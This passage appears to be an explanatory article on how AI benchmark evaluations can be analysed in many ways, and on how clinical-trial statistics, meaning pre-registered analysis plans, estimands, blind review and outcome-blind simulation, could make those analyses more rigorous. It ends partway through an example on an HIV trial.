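# Pre-registering the analysis of frontier AI evaluations by blinded simulation: methods from clinical trial statistics

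## Why an AI evaluation can be analysed in many ways, and why that matters

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the model a set of questions or tasks, score its output and summarise the scores in a few numbers. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and regulators, customers and other researchers rely on them. But evaluators make many decisions in getting from the model's answers to the published figures, so two competent evaluators can start with the same model and questions and reach different conclusions.

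Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer. In clinical trials, statisticians fix the analysis in a written plan before anyone sees which treatment did better. In some medical studies, researchers also choose the analysis by testing candidates on simulated data that don't reveal the real effect. Evaluators of frontier AI (the most capable current models) could do both. They would test candidate analyses on simulated results, choose one, and pre-register it by depositing a dated plan that others could later compare with what the evaluators did.

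### From one item to a headline number

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model answers cybersecurity questions better than the model it replaces. The steps from the model to the reported result are called the evaluation pipeline, which starts with choosing the items, the individual questions or tasks. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (published sets of items with a scoring method) on ten models. One benchmark was reported to have 47,910 questions, but its makers had released only 3,000 of them, and the audit used the 661 that were in English.

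Next, someone writes the prompt, which consists of the instructions, any worked examples, and the required answer format. On one task in the audit, Berriche and colleagues asked the same questions with no examples, with a few examples, and with a request to reason step by step. A typical model's scores varied by 7 percentage points across these prompts, and the most sensitive model's scores varied by 40.

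The harness is the software that presents items to a model, gives it tools and records what it does. It has its own settings, such as the maximum length of a reply and when to stop an unfinished attempt. These settings matter most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. These shifts are larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers routinely present as meaningful advances.

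Models usually answer with some randomness, so the team also decides how many times to run the model on each item. With several runs, the team can average the scores or count the item as solved if any run succeeds.

Evaluators must also decide how to score runs that yield no usable answer. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs as wrong, so that no model can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, leaves timeouts and unreadable replies out of the score and reports them separately. Both policies are reasonable, but they can produce very different scores. On one task in the cybersecurity audit, the model Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to 2 of 1,000 items and got both right. Its accuracy is 100% if the evaluator drops the unreadable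 replies, as that benchmark's own code does, and 0.2% if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

The scorer of the usable answers can be a program that looks for an exact match, a human, or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. The same replies from one model in the audit scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under a rule that compares only the start of the reply. An AI judge adds more settings, including its criteria, the order of the answers and the choice of judge model. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines the judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares systems by their win rates. Rerunning the identical set-up moved the total by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, so an item-by-item analysis includes a lot of noise that is not visible in the total.

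Finally, the team decides which metric will turn item scores into one figure, which older model to compare against, whether to match the two models item by item, and which statistical test to use.

Some of the largest score swings in the audit came from plain errors. One benchmark allowed five tokens (word fragments) of output, fewer than the service running GPT-5.4 would accept, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With 16 tokens it scored 81.4%. The first score is clearly wrong, but the choice is harder when both options are sound. For multiple-choice items, an evaluator can read the answer from generated text or take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. On one benchmark, Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 by 40 points with the first method and loses by 27 with the second. Berriche and colleagues regard neither method as generally better.

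*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 defensible set-ups, which differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up. Four models came first under at least one set-up, but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places by wide margins, and the other two won once each, by one item and by three. The scoring method mattered more than the order of the options or the wording. The sizes of these effects may not transfer to a frontier agent, because these are multiple-choice tests of fairly small models and the cybersecurity audit did not test whether its findings carry over to other fields.

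### What the statistical terms mean

The team with two models from the earlier example now has 200 items and runs each model once per item. The new model gets 130 right (65%) and the old one 116 (58%). The new model alone is right on 34 items, and the old model alone on 20. The new model runs out of time on 10 items, which the team counts as wrong.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity the team wants to know, here the difference between the two models' success rates over all questions of this kind, with a timeout counting as a failure. The 200 items are a sample of those questions. The *estimator* is the calculation that turns the sample into an estimate, here subtracting one model's success percentage from the other's, which gives 7 points.

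The *data-generating process* is everything that produced the 200 rows of results, including how people wrote and picked the questions, the randomness in each model's replies, the time limit and the scorer's mistakes. In a real evaluation, nobody knows this process completely.

A *confidence interval* puts a range around the estimate. Write b for the 34 items that only the new model got right, c for the 20 that only the old one got right, and n for the 200 items. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray from one sample of items to another, is

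√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or about 3.6 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.1 to 14.1 points.

*Coverage* is how often such intervals contain the true value over many repetitions. If the team repeatedly drew new sets of 200 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true difference. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the whole series of intervals. Any single interval either contains the true difference or does not, and the 95% figure holds only if the method's assumptions are correct.

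A test gives a P value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good and every other assumption of the test held. Here the test divides b − c by √(b + c), which gives 1.91 and a P value of 0.057. The team follows the common convention of declaring a difference only when the P value is 0.05 or below, so it declares none.

A *type I error*, or false positive, is declaring a difference where there is none. A test at the 5% level should do this in about one in twenty evaluations of equally good models. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. If the new model really were 7 points better, and the two models disagreed as often as they did here, a 200-item evaluation would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. The team would need about 430 items to reach 80% power.

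If the team drops the 10 timed-out items instead of counting them as wrong, the tally becomes 34 against 16 over 190 items, because the old model had answered 4 of the dropped items correctly. The gap grows to 9.5 points and the P value falls to 0.011. Dropping the timeouts also changes the question from how often the model succeeds to how often it succeeds when it finishes, but a headline would probably be the same either way. If the team instead keeps all 200 items but treats the two models' results as unrelated samples, ignoring that both answered the same questions, the P value is 0.15.

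Few benchmark papers report an interval or a statistical test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 experts, covered 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, all of which introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Of these, 16.0%, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo (2026) repeats the figure in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. It does not show whether those statistics were the right ones. Nor does it apply to frontier developers' own reports, because the review missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) criticises recent documents from some of the largest developers for giving very little reason for their choice of benchmarks, and for not making clear whether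 the developer ran others and left them out.

### Choosing after seeing the results

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one analysis that the team would have run whatever the data looked like. Suppose instead that the models are equally good and the team tries ten independent analyses, each at the 5% level. The chance that all ten correctly find nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

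1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A team that reports only the analysis that "worked" runs a 40% risk of a false claim while quoting 5%.

Real alternatives are seldom independent. For example, two ways of treating timeouts share nearly all their data and usually agree. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) measured how such overlap changes the false positive rate by simulating studies with no true effect. Testing ten uncorrelated outcomes gave false positives in roughly 40% of studies, as the formula predicts, and correlated outcomes gave fewer. The paper also simulated a researcher who tries twelve rules for excluding outliers from one dataset, with at least three tests per rule. Thirty-six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 84% of the time. The simulated rate was almost 30%, which is much lower because the tests overlap, but still close to six times the nominal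 rate. With ten outcomes or all twelve outlier rules, the rate hardly depended on sample size, so adding items to an evaluation may not fix the problem.

Flexible analysis can mislead researchers even when they act in good faith. The classic paper *False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that it can make a researcher more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to find correctly that there is none. This can happen even if a team runs only one test. For example, the team might decide to count timeouts as infrastructure failures only after seeing that the new model timed out a lot, so its choice of analysis depends on the data. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the argument that the P value then loses its meaning, because different data would have led to a different test.

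The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Greenland and colleagues point out that a P value may be large because someone selected it for being large. A developer who wants to report that a new model is no more capable of cyberattacks than the last one would benefit from an analysis that finds no difference.

### Reporting every choice, fixing one, choosing well

People often confuse three different remedies for this problem. Evaluators can report the results of all reasonable analyses, fix one analysis in advance, or put effort into finding a good one.

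Researchers can report everything systematically through multiverse analysis, in which they list the defensible options at each step, run every combination and publish the spread of results. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applies this method to an earlier study, producing 3,072 versions of the analysis. Six versions matched the original on all four outcomes, and about a third supported at least one opposite claim. This shows readers that the original result was fragile, but they still have to decide which version to believe. It is also hard to list every option. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 project in which many teams analysed the same question, and the choices the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in results.

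Pre-registration fixes the analysis in advance. This stops evaluators from choosing an analysis based on the results, or at least lets outsiders see where they departed from their plan. It doesn't ensure that the plan is good. A team could register the rule that drops unreadable replies, follow it, and report that Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. The team could also tune the prompt towards the result it wants before registering the plan.

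Researchers who use an AI judge commonly check it against a sample of human ratings, find good agreement, and then run their statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this practice inflated the false positive rate, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. Pre-registering the same analysis would not have lowered that rate.

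Simulation can help a team choose a good test. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) explains that its strength is that researchers know the true answer, because they write the process that generates the data. The team with 200 items could generate thousands of artificial evaluations in which the two models are equally good, count how often each candidate test gives a significant result, and discard the tests that do so much more than 5% of the time. It would then simulate a real gap of, say, 7 points and compare the power of the remaining tests. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* also recommends this order, because a test that gives significant results too easily will appear powerful for that reason alone. How well the chosen test works on the real evaluation depends on how closely the simulation matches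 the process that generates the real data, which the team does not fully know.

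## What a clinical trial's statistical analysis plan fixes, and when

In a typical drug trial, a computer randomly assigns patients to a new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which. The list of assignments stays concealed until the end of the trial. This blinding also protects the analysis, because statisticians can study the incoming data without learning which treatment is doing better. Breaking the blind means matching each patient's results to the treatment they received.

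The main guidance on planning the analysis is in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). E9 is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It is not binding, so a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

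### From the protocol to the broken blind

Before the trial begins, the sponsor writes a protocol for the whole study. Its statistical section gives the main features of the analysis, including the primary variable (the outcome that decides the trial, usually only one), the hypothesis, which patients the analysis will include, and how it will handle foreseeable problems such as dropouts. The statisticians then write the statistical analysis plan (SAP), which adds the technical detail needed to carry out the analysis.

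A trial's statisticians can finish the statistical analysis plan (SAP) after the first patient enrols. After the last observation on the last patient, they carry out a blind review, in which they inspect the data while the treatment assignments are still hidden. They can then decide which patients or records to exclude, define outliers, and reconsider which type of test to use. They can also add covariates (patient characteristics, such as age, that help predict the outcome) if other recent research has shown that these matter. The blind review lets them respond to unforeseen problems in the real data without knowing which decision would favour the new drug.

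If the blind review leads the statisticians to change a main feature of the analysis, they record the change in a protocol amendment. For smaller changes, they only update the statistical analysis plan (SAP). They then finalise the SAP, break the blind, and formally record the date of each, so that a regulator can check that the plan came first. The trial report also has to distinguish decisions the statisticians made before they had access to the treatment codes from those they made afterwards.

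Blinding can fail even if nobody opens the list of treatment assignments. Suppose a drug slows the heart by 20 beats a minute. A chart of all patients' heart rates might then show two humps, and a statistician could guess which patients were taking the drug. The FDA's E9 guidance calls for special care in such cases but does not specify what to do.

Only analyses in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory, meaning that they can provide firm evidence for a claim. This is because, as with AI evaluations, a 5% error rate doesn't hold for an analysis that someone chose after seeing the results. Amendments from the blind review avoid this problem because the people who wrote them had not seen how the treatments compared. Sponsors may still run unplanned analyses, but they must label them as such, and regulators are unlikely to accept that a drug works based on an exploratory subgroup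 analysis alone.

### The contents of the plan

E9 has little detail on what an SAP must contain. Gamble, Krishan and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for the content of statistical analysis plans in clinical trials*, found no existing guidance and developed a minimum list. They put 110 candidate items to trial statisticians, journal editors, regulators and others in a two-round survey. The 54 people who completed both rounds agreed on 46 items. Twelve experts then settled on 63. After testing these in five SAPs, the team merged overlapping items, which left 55 in six groups.

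| Group | What the SAP records |
|---|---|
| Administrative information | Trial registration, versions of the SAP and protocol, revisions with their reasons and timing, authors and signatures |
| Introduction | Background and objectives |
| Study methods | Design, randomisation, sample size, interim analyses and stopping rules, timing of the outcome measurements |
| Statistical principles | Significance level, confidence intervals, correction for multiple tests, definitions of adherence and of the analysis sets |
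| Trial population | Screening, eligibility, recruitment, withdrawals, characteristics of patients at the start |
| Analysis | Exact outcome definitions, statistical methods, fallback methods if assumptions fail, missing data, sensitivity and subgroup analyses, harms, software |

### Which patients count

Some patients stop taking their drug, miss appointments or turn out not to have met the entry criteria. The SAP therefore defines analysis sets, the groups of patients whose data enter each analysis. The *full analysis set* includes, as nearly as possible, everyone who was randomised, whatever they did afterwards. The *per protocol set* contains the patients who followed the protocol well enough, for example by taking the drug for a minimum period.

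The choice can determine the result. In an invented trial, 400 patients with high blood pressure receive either a new drug or an old one, and success means reaching a target pressure at week 12. The new drug makes some patients dizzy, so 40 of the 200 on it stop taking it, compared with 10 of the 200 on the old drug.

| Patients in the analysis | New drug | Old drug | Gap | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
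| Everyone randomised | 116 of 200 (58%) | 108 of 200 (54%) | 4 points | 0.42 |
| Only those who kept taking their drug | 108 of 160 (67.5%) | 105 of 190 (55%) | 12 points | 0.02 |

Only 8 of the 40 patients who stopped the new drug reached the target. Leaving out everyone who stopped removes many more failures from the new drug's group than from the old drug's. Random assignment had made the two groups comparable, and this exclusion undoes that. FDA's E9 text warns that the resulting bias may be severe. It makes the full analysis set the normal basis for a trial that aims to show one treatment is better, and recommends also running the per protocol analysis so that readers can see any difference.

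The full analysis set loses this advantage in a trial that aims to show a new drug is *not worse* than an old one, because patients who abandon their treatment tend to make the groups look alike, which helps the sponsor's case. An AI developer trying to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one would need to be similarly careful with failed runs.

### Stating the question exactly

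The gaps of 4 and 12 points answer different questions, and E9 in its 1998 form gave sponsors no standard way to state which question they were asking. The ICH added one in 2019 with an addendum, E9(R1), which defines an estimand by five attributes. For the blood pressure trial they might be:

- **Treatment:** the new drug once a day, compared with the old drug once a day.
- **Population:** adults with high blood pressure.
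- **Variable:** whether a patient has reached the target pressure at week 12.
- **Intercurrent events:** what the analysis does about patients who stop taking their drug.
- **Population-level summary:** the difference between the two success percentages.

An *intercurrent event* occurs after treatment starts and affects either the meaning of the outcome measurement or whether the measurement exists. Examples include stopping the drug, taking an additional "rescue" medicine, and dying. Intercurrent events are distinct from missing data. A patient who has stopped the drug can still have their blood pressure taken at week 12, but the sponsor must decide whether that reading is relevant.

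E9(R1) describes five strategies. Under the *treatment policy* strategy, the week-12 reading counts whether or not the patient stopped, which gives 58% against 54%. Under the *composite* strategy, stopping counts as a failure, so the result is 108 of 200 (54%) against 105 of 200 (52.5%). The *while on treatment* strategy uses readings only up to when the patient stopped. The *hypothetical* strategy estimates what would have happened if nobody had stopped, which statisticians have to model because nobody observed it. The *principal stratum* strategy includes only patients who would tolerate either drug. Nobody can identify these patients with certainty, because each patient took only one drug.

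The 12-point gap isn't a sound answer to any of these questions, because the 160 people who tolerated the new drug and the 190 who tolerated the old one may differ in other ways. A team that writes down its estimand first is more likely to notice this. AI evaluators have to make a similar decision about runs that time out or end in a refusal.

### Who may see interim results

Some trials need someone to compare the treatment groups before the trial ends. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a US study of drugs for irregular heartbeat, researchers stopped two of the drugs in 1989 because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. But early comparisons create statistical and practical problems.

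Each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. If a team tests once at the halfway point and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, the overall false positive rate is about 8.3%. Testing at roughly the 2.9% level both times brings it back to 5%. The protocol or an amendment must therefore set out the schedule and stopping rules before anyone sees unblinded data.

People who know a trial's interim results may behave differently. Doctors who hear that a drug is doing poorly, for example, might enrol fewer patients or follow them less carefully. Many sponsors therefore set up an independent data monitoring committee, which includes clinical scientists and statisticians, to examine the unblinded results and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The committee keeps records of its meetings and the interim results, which others can inspect afterwards. The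 doctors running the trial learn only the decision. Statisticians who worked on an unblinded interim analysis also stay out of the later blind review.

FDA's newer draft guidance, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), goes further and strongly recommends that only the committee and a separate statistical group, preferably from outside the sponsor, see unblinded interim results. Relabelling the treatments "A" and "B" is not enough to make a summary safe to share with the sponsor's team. Decisions can also reveal interim results. If a formula determines how much a trial increases its sample size, anyone who knows it can work backwards from the new size to the interim effect. Sponsors can limit this by allowing only a few possible sizes or by keeping the formula in a confidential document.

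Sponsors can look at pooled data more freely. In the blood pressure trial, the 56% success rate across all 400 patients doesn't show which drug is ahead, so sponsors could check it and enlarge the trial if the original assumptions were wrong.

### When regulators ask for simulation

FDA's E20 draft covers adaptive designs, in which a trial can change in planned ways as results come in. For example, a trial might start with two doses and drop one halfway. Statisticians can calculate the false positive rate of a simple design with a formula, but they often have to use simulation for complicated ones. When the case for a design depends on simulation, the draft calls for a full report before the trial starts.

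The sponsor simulates many trials of a drug that does nothing, using assumed values for quantities such as success and dropout rates, and counts the false positives, as in the earlier AI example. The draft suggests that 100,000 or more repetitions may be important for this count. If the true false positive rate is 5%, the standard error of the simulated rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000), or about 0.07 percentage points. With 1,000 repetitions it would be about 0.7 points, too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 6%. Fewer repetitions may be enough to estimate power.

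The report should normally also give interval coverage, bias and expected sample size, and compare the design with a simpler one whose behaviour is well understood. Sponsors must justify their assumptions, document the algorithms and make the random numbers reproducible. They may also compare different statistical methods for testing and estimation, so the simulations can help them choose an estimator.

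The draft acknowledges a weakness in this approach. The false positive rate can depend on *nuisance parameters*, quantities not of interest in themselves, such as the success rate on the old drug. Even for the simplest designs, nobody can simulate every combination of these. The draft therefore calls for additional justification for any design whose error rate is known only from simulation.

E20, which the ICH released for comment in June 2025, still appears to be a draft. The only final guideline listed from the June 2026 assembly in Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* concerns good clinical practice, and the November adoption covered in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* concerns drug stability. Until E20 is final, existing regional guidance remains valid, including the 2019 guidance on adaptive designs in which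 FDA also asks for simulation reports when a sponsor relies on simulations. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports some companies' complaint that they would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one.

### Whether commitments made in advance change results

The best-known evidence comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

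All 25 later trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US database, before publishing their results, and none of the earlier ones had. Registration requires researchers to name their primary outcome, so they can't promote whichever outcome looks best. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported significant benefits on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that without registration many of these trials might have appeared as successes, making the later period look much like the earlier one.

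They tested several other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons in the later trials don't explain the change. Neither does a shift away from industry funding, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become more involved in designing and running its trials.

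The type of outcome also changed. Going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about half the earlier trials measured things like artery width, blood pressure or weight, while 21 of the 25 later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events. This change doesn't explain the drop, even though it is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent their death. Among trials that counted clinical events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with only 1 of the 21 later ones.

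Timing is a bigger difficulty, because twelve of the later trials had funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they probably registered partway through. Registration may have limited what they could report, but it can't have shaped their original plans. And because every later trial registered and no earlier trial did, the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, which covers medicine more broadly, 33 of the 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Null results are thus common in large trials generally, though the later trials' 8% is still low.

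Also, the study is about naming an outcome in advance, which is much less than writing a full SAP. It gives some reason to think public commitments reduce false positives, but it can't show how much a detailed analysis plan adds.

### Whether researchers follow their plans

A plan constrains researchers only if they follow it. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* (Cro, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 101 randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in early 2018. Of these, 89 had a publicly available protocol or SAP with a planned analysis. The reviewers compared the earliest version of each plan with the published article, checking the patients included, the statistical model, the covariates and the handling of missing data. They counted a discrepancy as explained if it was noted in a later version of the plan or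 in the article.

The review found at least one unexplained discrepancy in 54 of the 89 trials (61%). Only 22 (25%) clearly had none, and the other 13 reported their methods too poorly to tell. The review didn't test whether the changes made the treatments look better, so it doesn't show how much harm they did.

Other reviews find frequent departures, but the rates vary with what the reviewers compare. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* covers three earlier studies that checked analysis methods, which found discrepancies in as few as 3 of 42 trials and as many as 7 of 8. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations*, found discrepancies in 26% of 115 German studies, but they compared designs, blinding and outcomes rather than statistical methods. Outside clinical trials, *Comparing dream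 to reality* examined 27 early preregistered studies and found that 24 had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose.

The trials that Cro and colleagues reviewed also documented dates and blinding poorly. Of the 89 original plans, 41 were dated before recruitment began and 21 had no date. Only 11 of the 101 trials stated that the statistician remained blinded until the SAP was signed off. In the others, a reader can't rule out that someone wrote the plan after seeing the results.

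Of the trials with a separate SAP, 48% had an unexplained discrepancy, compared with 74% of those without one. This may be because detailed plans leave less room for improvisation, or because more careful teams write SAPs. Unexplained discrepancies were more common in trials that published their plan before their results (74%) than in those that released both together (47%), possibly because the latter teams could supply a plan that already matched what they had done. If so, a low rate of discrepancies doesn't necessarily mean that researchers stuck to their original intentions.

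Many of the problems came from gaps in the plans. Cro and colleagues separated *changes*, where the published analysis contradicted the plan, from *additions*, where the plan had left the choice open. For example, if a team planned to adjust for "important" covariates without specifying how to choose them, its later choice counts as an addition. Their tables list 53 unexplained additions and 46 unexplained changes. The imbalance was greatest for missing data, with 13 additions and 3 changes. In 9 of those 13 trials, the original plan contained nothing about missing data.

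## How medical studies choose an estimator by outcome-blind simulation

To fill the gaps that Cro and colleagues found in many trial plans, a team has to decide in advance how to handle problems such as missing data. But the team often can't tell which method will work best on its data. To find out, some medical statisticians try the candidate methods on simulated data, then write the best one into the statistical analysis plan (SAP).

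*The Causal Roadmap and Simulations to Improve the Rigor and Reproducibility* (Nance, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes how to choose an estimator by outcome-blind simulation. It starts from the Causal Roadmap, a series of eight steps for answering causal questions.

### What the first six steps leave open

The table applies the eight steps to one of their two examples, a study of the health records of people with diabetes.

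| Step | In the diabetes study |
|---|---|
| 1. Research question | Do SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, affect the risk of kidney disease? |
| 2. Causal model | What influences what: for example, heart disease may affect both a patient's choice of drug and their kidneys |
| 3. Causal effect | The two-year risk if every patient took the drug throughout, minus the risk if none did |
| 4. Observed data | Personal characteristics, plus drug use and diagnoses in 60-day periods over two years |
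| 5. Identifiability | Whether these data could reveal the effect, and under what assumptions |
| 6. Statistical model and estimand | A formula for the effect in terms of the recorded data |
| 7. Estimation | The estimator and its confidence interval |
| 8. Interpretation | What the result means, given the assumptions |

Steps 5 and 6 matter most when nobody randomised the treatment. If richer patients take the drug more often and also have healthier kidneys for other reasons, a simple comparison will make the drug look better than it is. Researchers can correct for income if the records contain it, but not for a cause that nobody recorded. They also need patients of every type both on and off the drug, since otherwise they have nobody to compare. If these and a few other assumptions hold, the causal effect equals a quantity, called the statistical estimand, that researchers could calculate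 exactly from an unlimited supply of such records.

Real records are limited, so the researchers need an estimator, and they can choose among several kinds for the same estimand. One kind uses each patient's *propensity score*, the probability that someone with those characteristics would take the drug, and gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to receive the treatment they got. Another predicts each patient's risk with and without the drug and averages the difference. Doubly robust methods use both predictions, so the estimate can still be accurate if one of them is wrong. Nance and colleagues use a doubly robust method called targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE), which starts from the predicted risks and adjusts them using the propensity scores.

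A team that has settled on TMLE must still choose the algorithms that make the predictions, a method for calculating the confidence interval, and a way to handle extreme propensity scores. A patient who took the drug despite having only a 1% chance of doing so stands in for 100 similar patients, and one with a 0.1% chance stands in for 1,000, so a few such patients can dominate the result. The team could treat every score below 1% as if it were 1%, which makes the estimate less variable but may bias it.

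Mathematical theory can shorten the list of methods, but it often can't show which will do best on a particular dataset. Researchers may therefore reuse old code or accept a software package's default settings. Or they may try several methods and report the most favourable result, which the SAP is supposed to prevent.

### Keeping some of the data and inventing the rest

Nance and colleagues run their simulations after collecting the data but before estimating the real effect, so they can use *plasmode simulation*, which takes part of its data from a real dataset and generates the rest. Simulations built entirely from equations often miss complications in real data, such as correlations among age, income and illness.

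In an *outcome-blind simulation*, researchers keep the patients' real background characteristics but simulate the outcomes, and often the treatments, using a treatment effect of known size. In a *treatment-blind simulation*, they keep the real outcomes but shuffle the treatment labels. Shuffling removes any true difference between the groups, so every significant result is a false positive. A later section explains how AI evaluators could shuffle model names in much the same way.

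The term "outcome-blind" can be misleading, because analysts may still see some outcome data. Dang, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence*, use it for any simulation that contains no information about how treatment and outcome are related in the real data. Analysts can know, for example, that 4% of all patients developed kidney disease, as long as they don't know the percentage among those who took the drug. Blind review in a clinical trial follows the same principle, and Nance and colleagues present their method as consistent with it.

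### Four decisions before the simulation starts

The researchers first fix the set of candidate estimators, which must all target the same estimand. In a trial across clinics of different sizes, one method might estimate the effect in the average clinic and another the effect on the average patient. A simulation can't show which is better, because they estimate different quantities.

Second, they specify the simulated data-generating process. It should include whatever is likely to cause trouble in the real analysis, such as a rare outcome, a small number of clinics or many missing results.

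Third, they choose how to measure performance. Suppose a drug really lowers a risk by 5 percentage points, and a team runs two methods on many simulated datasets.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated reduction | 5 points | 4 points |
| Bias | 0 | −1 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 2 | 1 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 4 | 2 |
| Oracle coverage | 95% | 83% |

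*Bias* is the average estimate minus the true effect. *Variance* measures how much the estimates differ from one simulated dataset to the next, and equals the square of their standard deviation. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Method B has a lower mean squared error because its estimates are usually closer to the truth.

Method B's confidence intervals are worse, though. *Oracle coverage* is the share of 95% intervals that contain the truth when the team builds them from the actual spread of the estimates across the simulation, which nobody would know in a real study. Method B's intervals extend 1.96 points either way, but their centres are off by 1 point on average, so only 83% of them contain the truth. Oracle coverage shows whether an estimator's bias is large enough to make its intervals unreliable.

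*Interval coverage* is how often the intervals contain the truth when the standard error is estimated from each dataset, as a real analyst would do. If the formula for method A always gave a standard error of 1.5 instead of 2, its intervals would be too narrow and contain the truth only about 86% of the time. The team could fix this with a better formula. Method B's problem is in the estimates themselves, so a more accurate standard error wouldn't remove it.

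Finally, the team writes down a rule for choosing the estimator. In both of their examples, Nance and colleagues first settle part of the estimation and then compare the remaining options.

The simulation requires working code for every candidate estimator, so the team also finds many of the bugs before it runs the real comparison.

### A diabetes study with invented treatments and outcomes

The diabetes example is a simplified exercise based on a real study of diabetes drugs and dementia, *Applying the causal roadmap to longitudinal national Danish registry data* (Nance, Mertens and colleagues, 2023). Estimation is difficult mainly because few patients take the drug for the full two years, few develop dementia, and some disappear from the records early.

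The simulation used the patients' real age, sex, education, income and neighbourhood deprivation. A flexible machine-learning method generated everything that happened afterwards, including drug use, other illnesses, kidney disease and when each patient's record ended. It simulated each 60-day period from the patient's history up to that point. The team then removed this method from the list of candidates, presumably because it would have had an unfair advantage in predicting data it had generated.

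The team made 1,000 datasets of 70,000 patients each. To find the true effect, it simulated a million patients with everyone taking the drug, and again with nobody taking it, and compared the risks.

All the candidates were versions of TMLE that differed in whether they discarded irrelevant patient characteristics before making predictions and whether they limited extreme propensity scores. For the confidence interval, the team compared a formula with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data. The first stage of the rule selected the estimator with the lowest variance among those with oracle coverage close to 95%. The second stage selected the interval method that gave the narrowest intervals while keeping interval coverage close to 95%.

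Discarding irrelevant characteristics improved the variance and the oracle coverage. Limiting the propensity scores made no meaningful difference, so the team did not limit them. The formula and the bootstrap had similar coverage, and the team chose the formula because it was faster to compute. Two of the three comparisons were close to ties, which suggests that a selection rule should also include a way to break ties.

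### An HIV trial with shuffled clinics

SEARCH-Youth was a randomised trial in rural Uganda and Kenya for people aged 15 to 24 with HIV. Fourteen clinics offered extra support, such as more flexible appointments and faster test results, and 14 gave the usual care. The main outcome was viral suppression after two years, meaning that a blood test found very little virus.

Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so the trial in effect compared 28 clinics, which is a small number for many statistical methods. Some patients also had no test result. This can create a false difference between the groups if patients who are doing badly are more likely to miss the test, and more so in one group than the other. Suppose two clinics each have 100 patients, 80 of them suppressed. If everyone at the first clinic takes the test, its measured suppression rate is 80%. If half of the 20 unsuppressed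 patients at the second clinic miss the test, its measured rate is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

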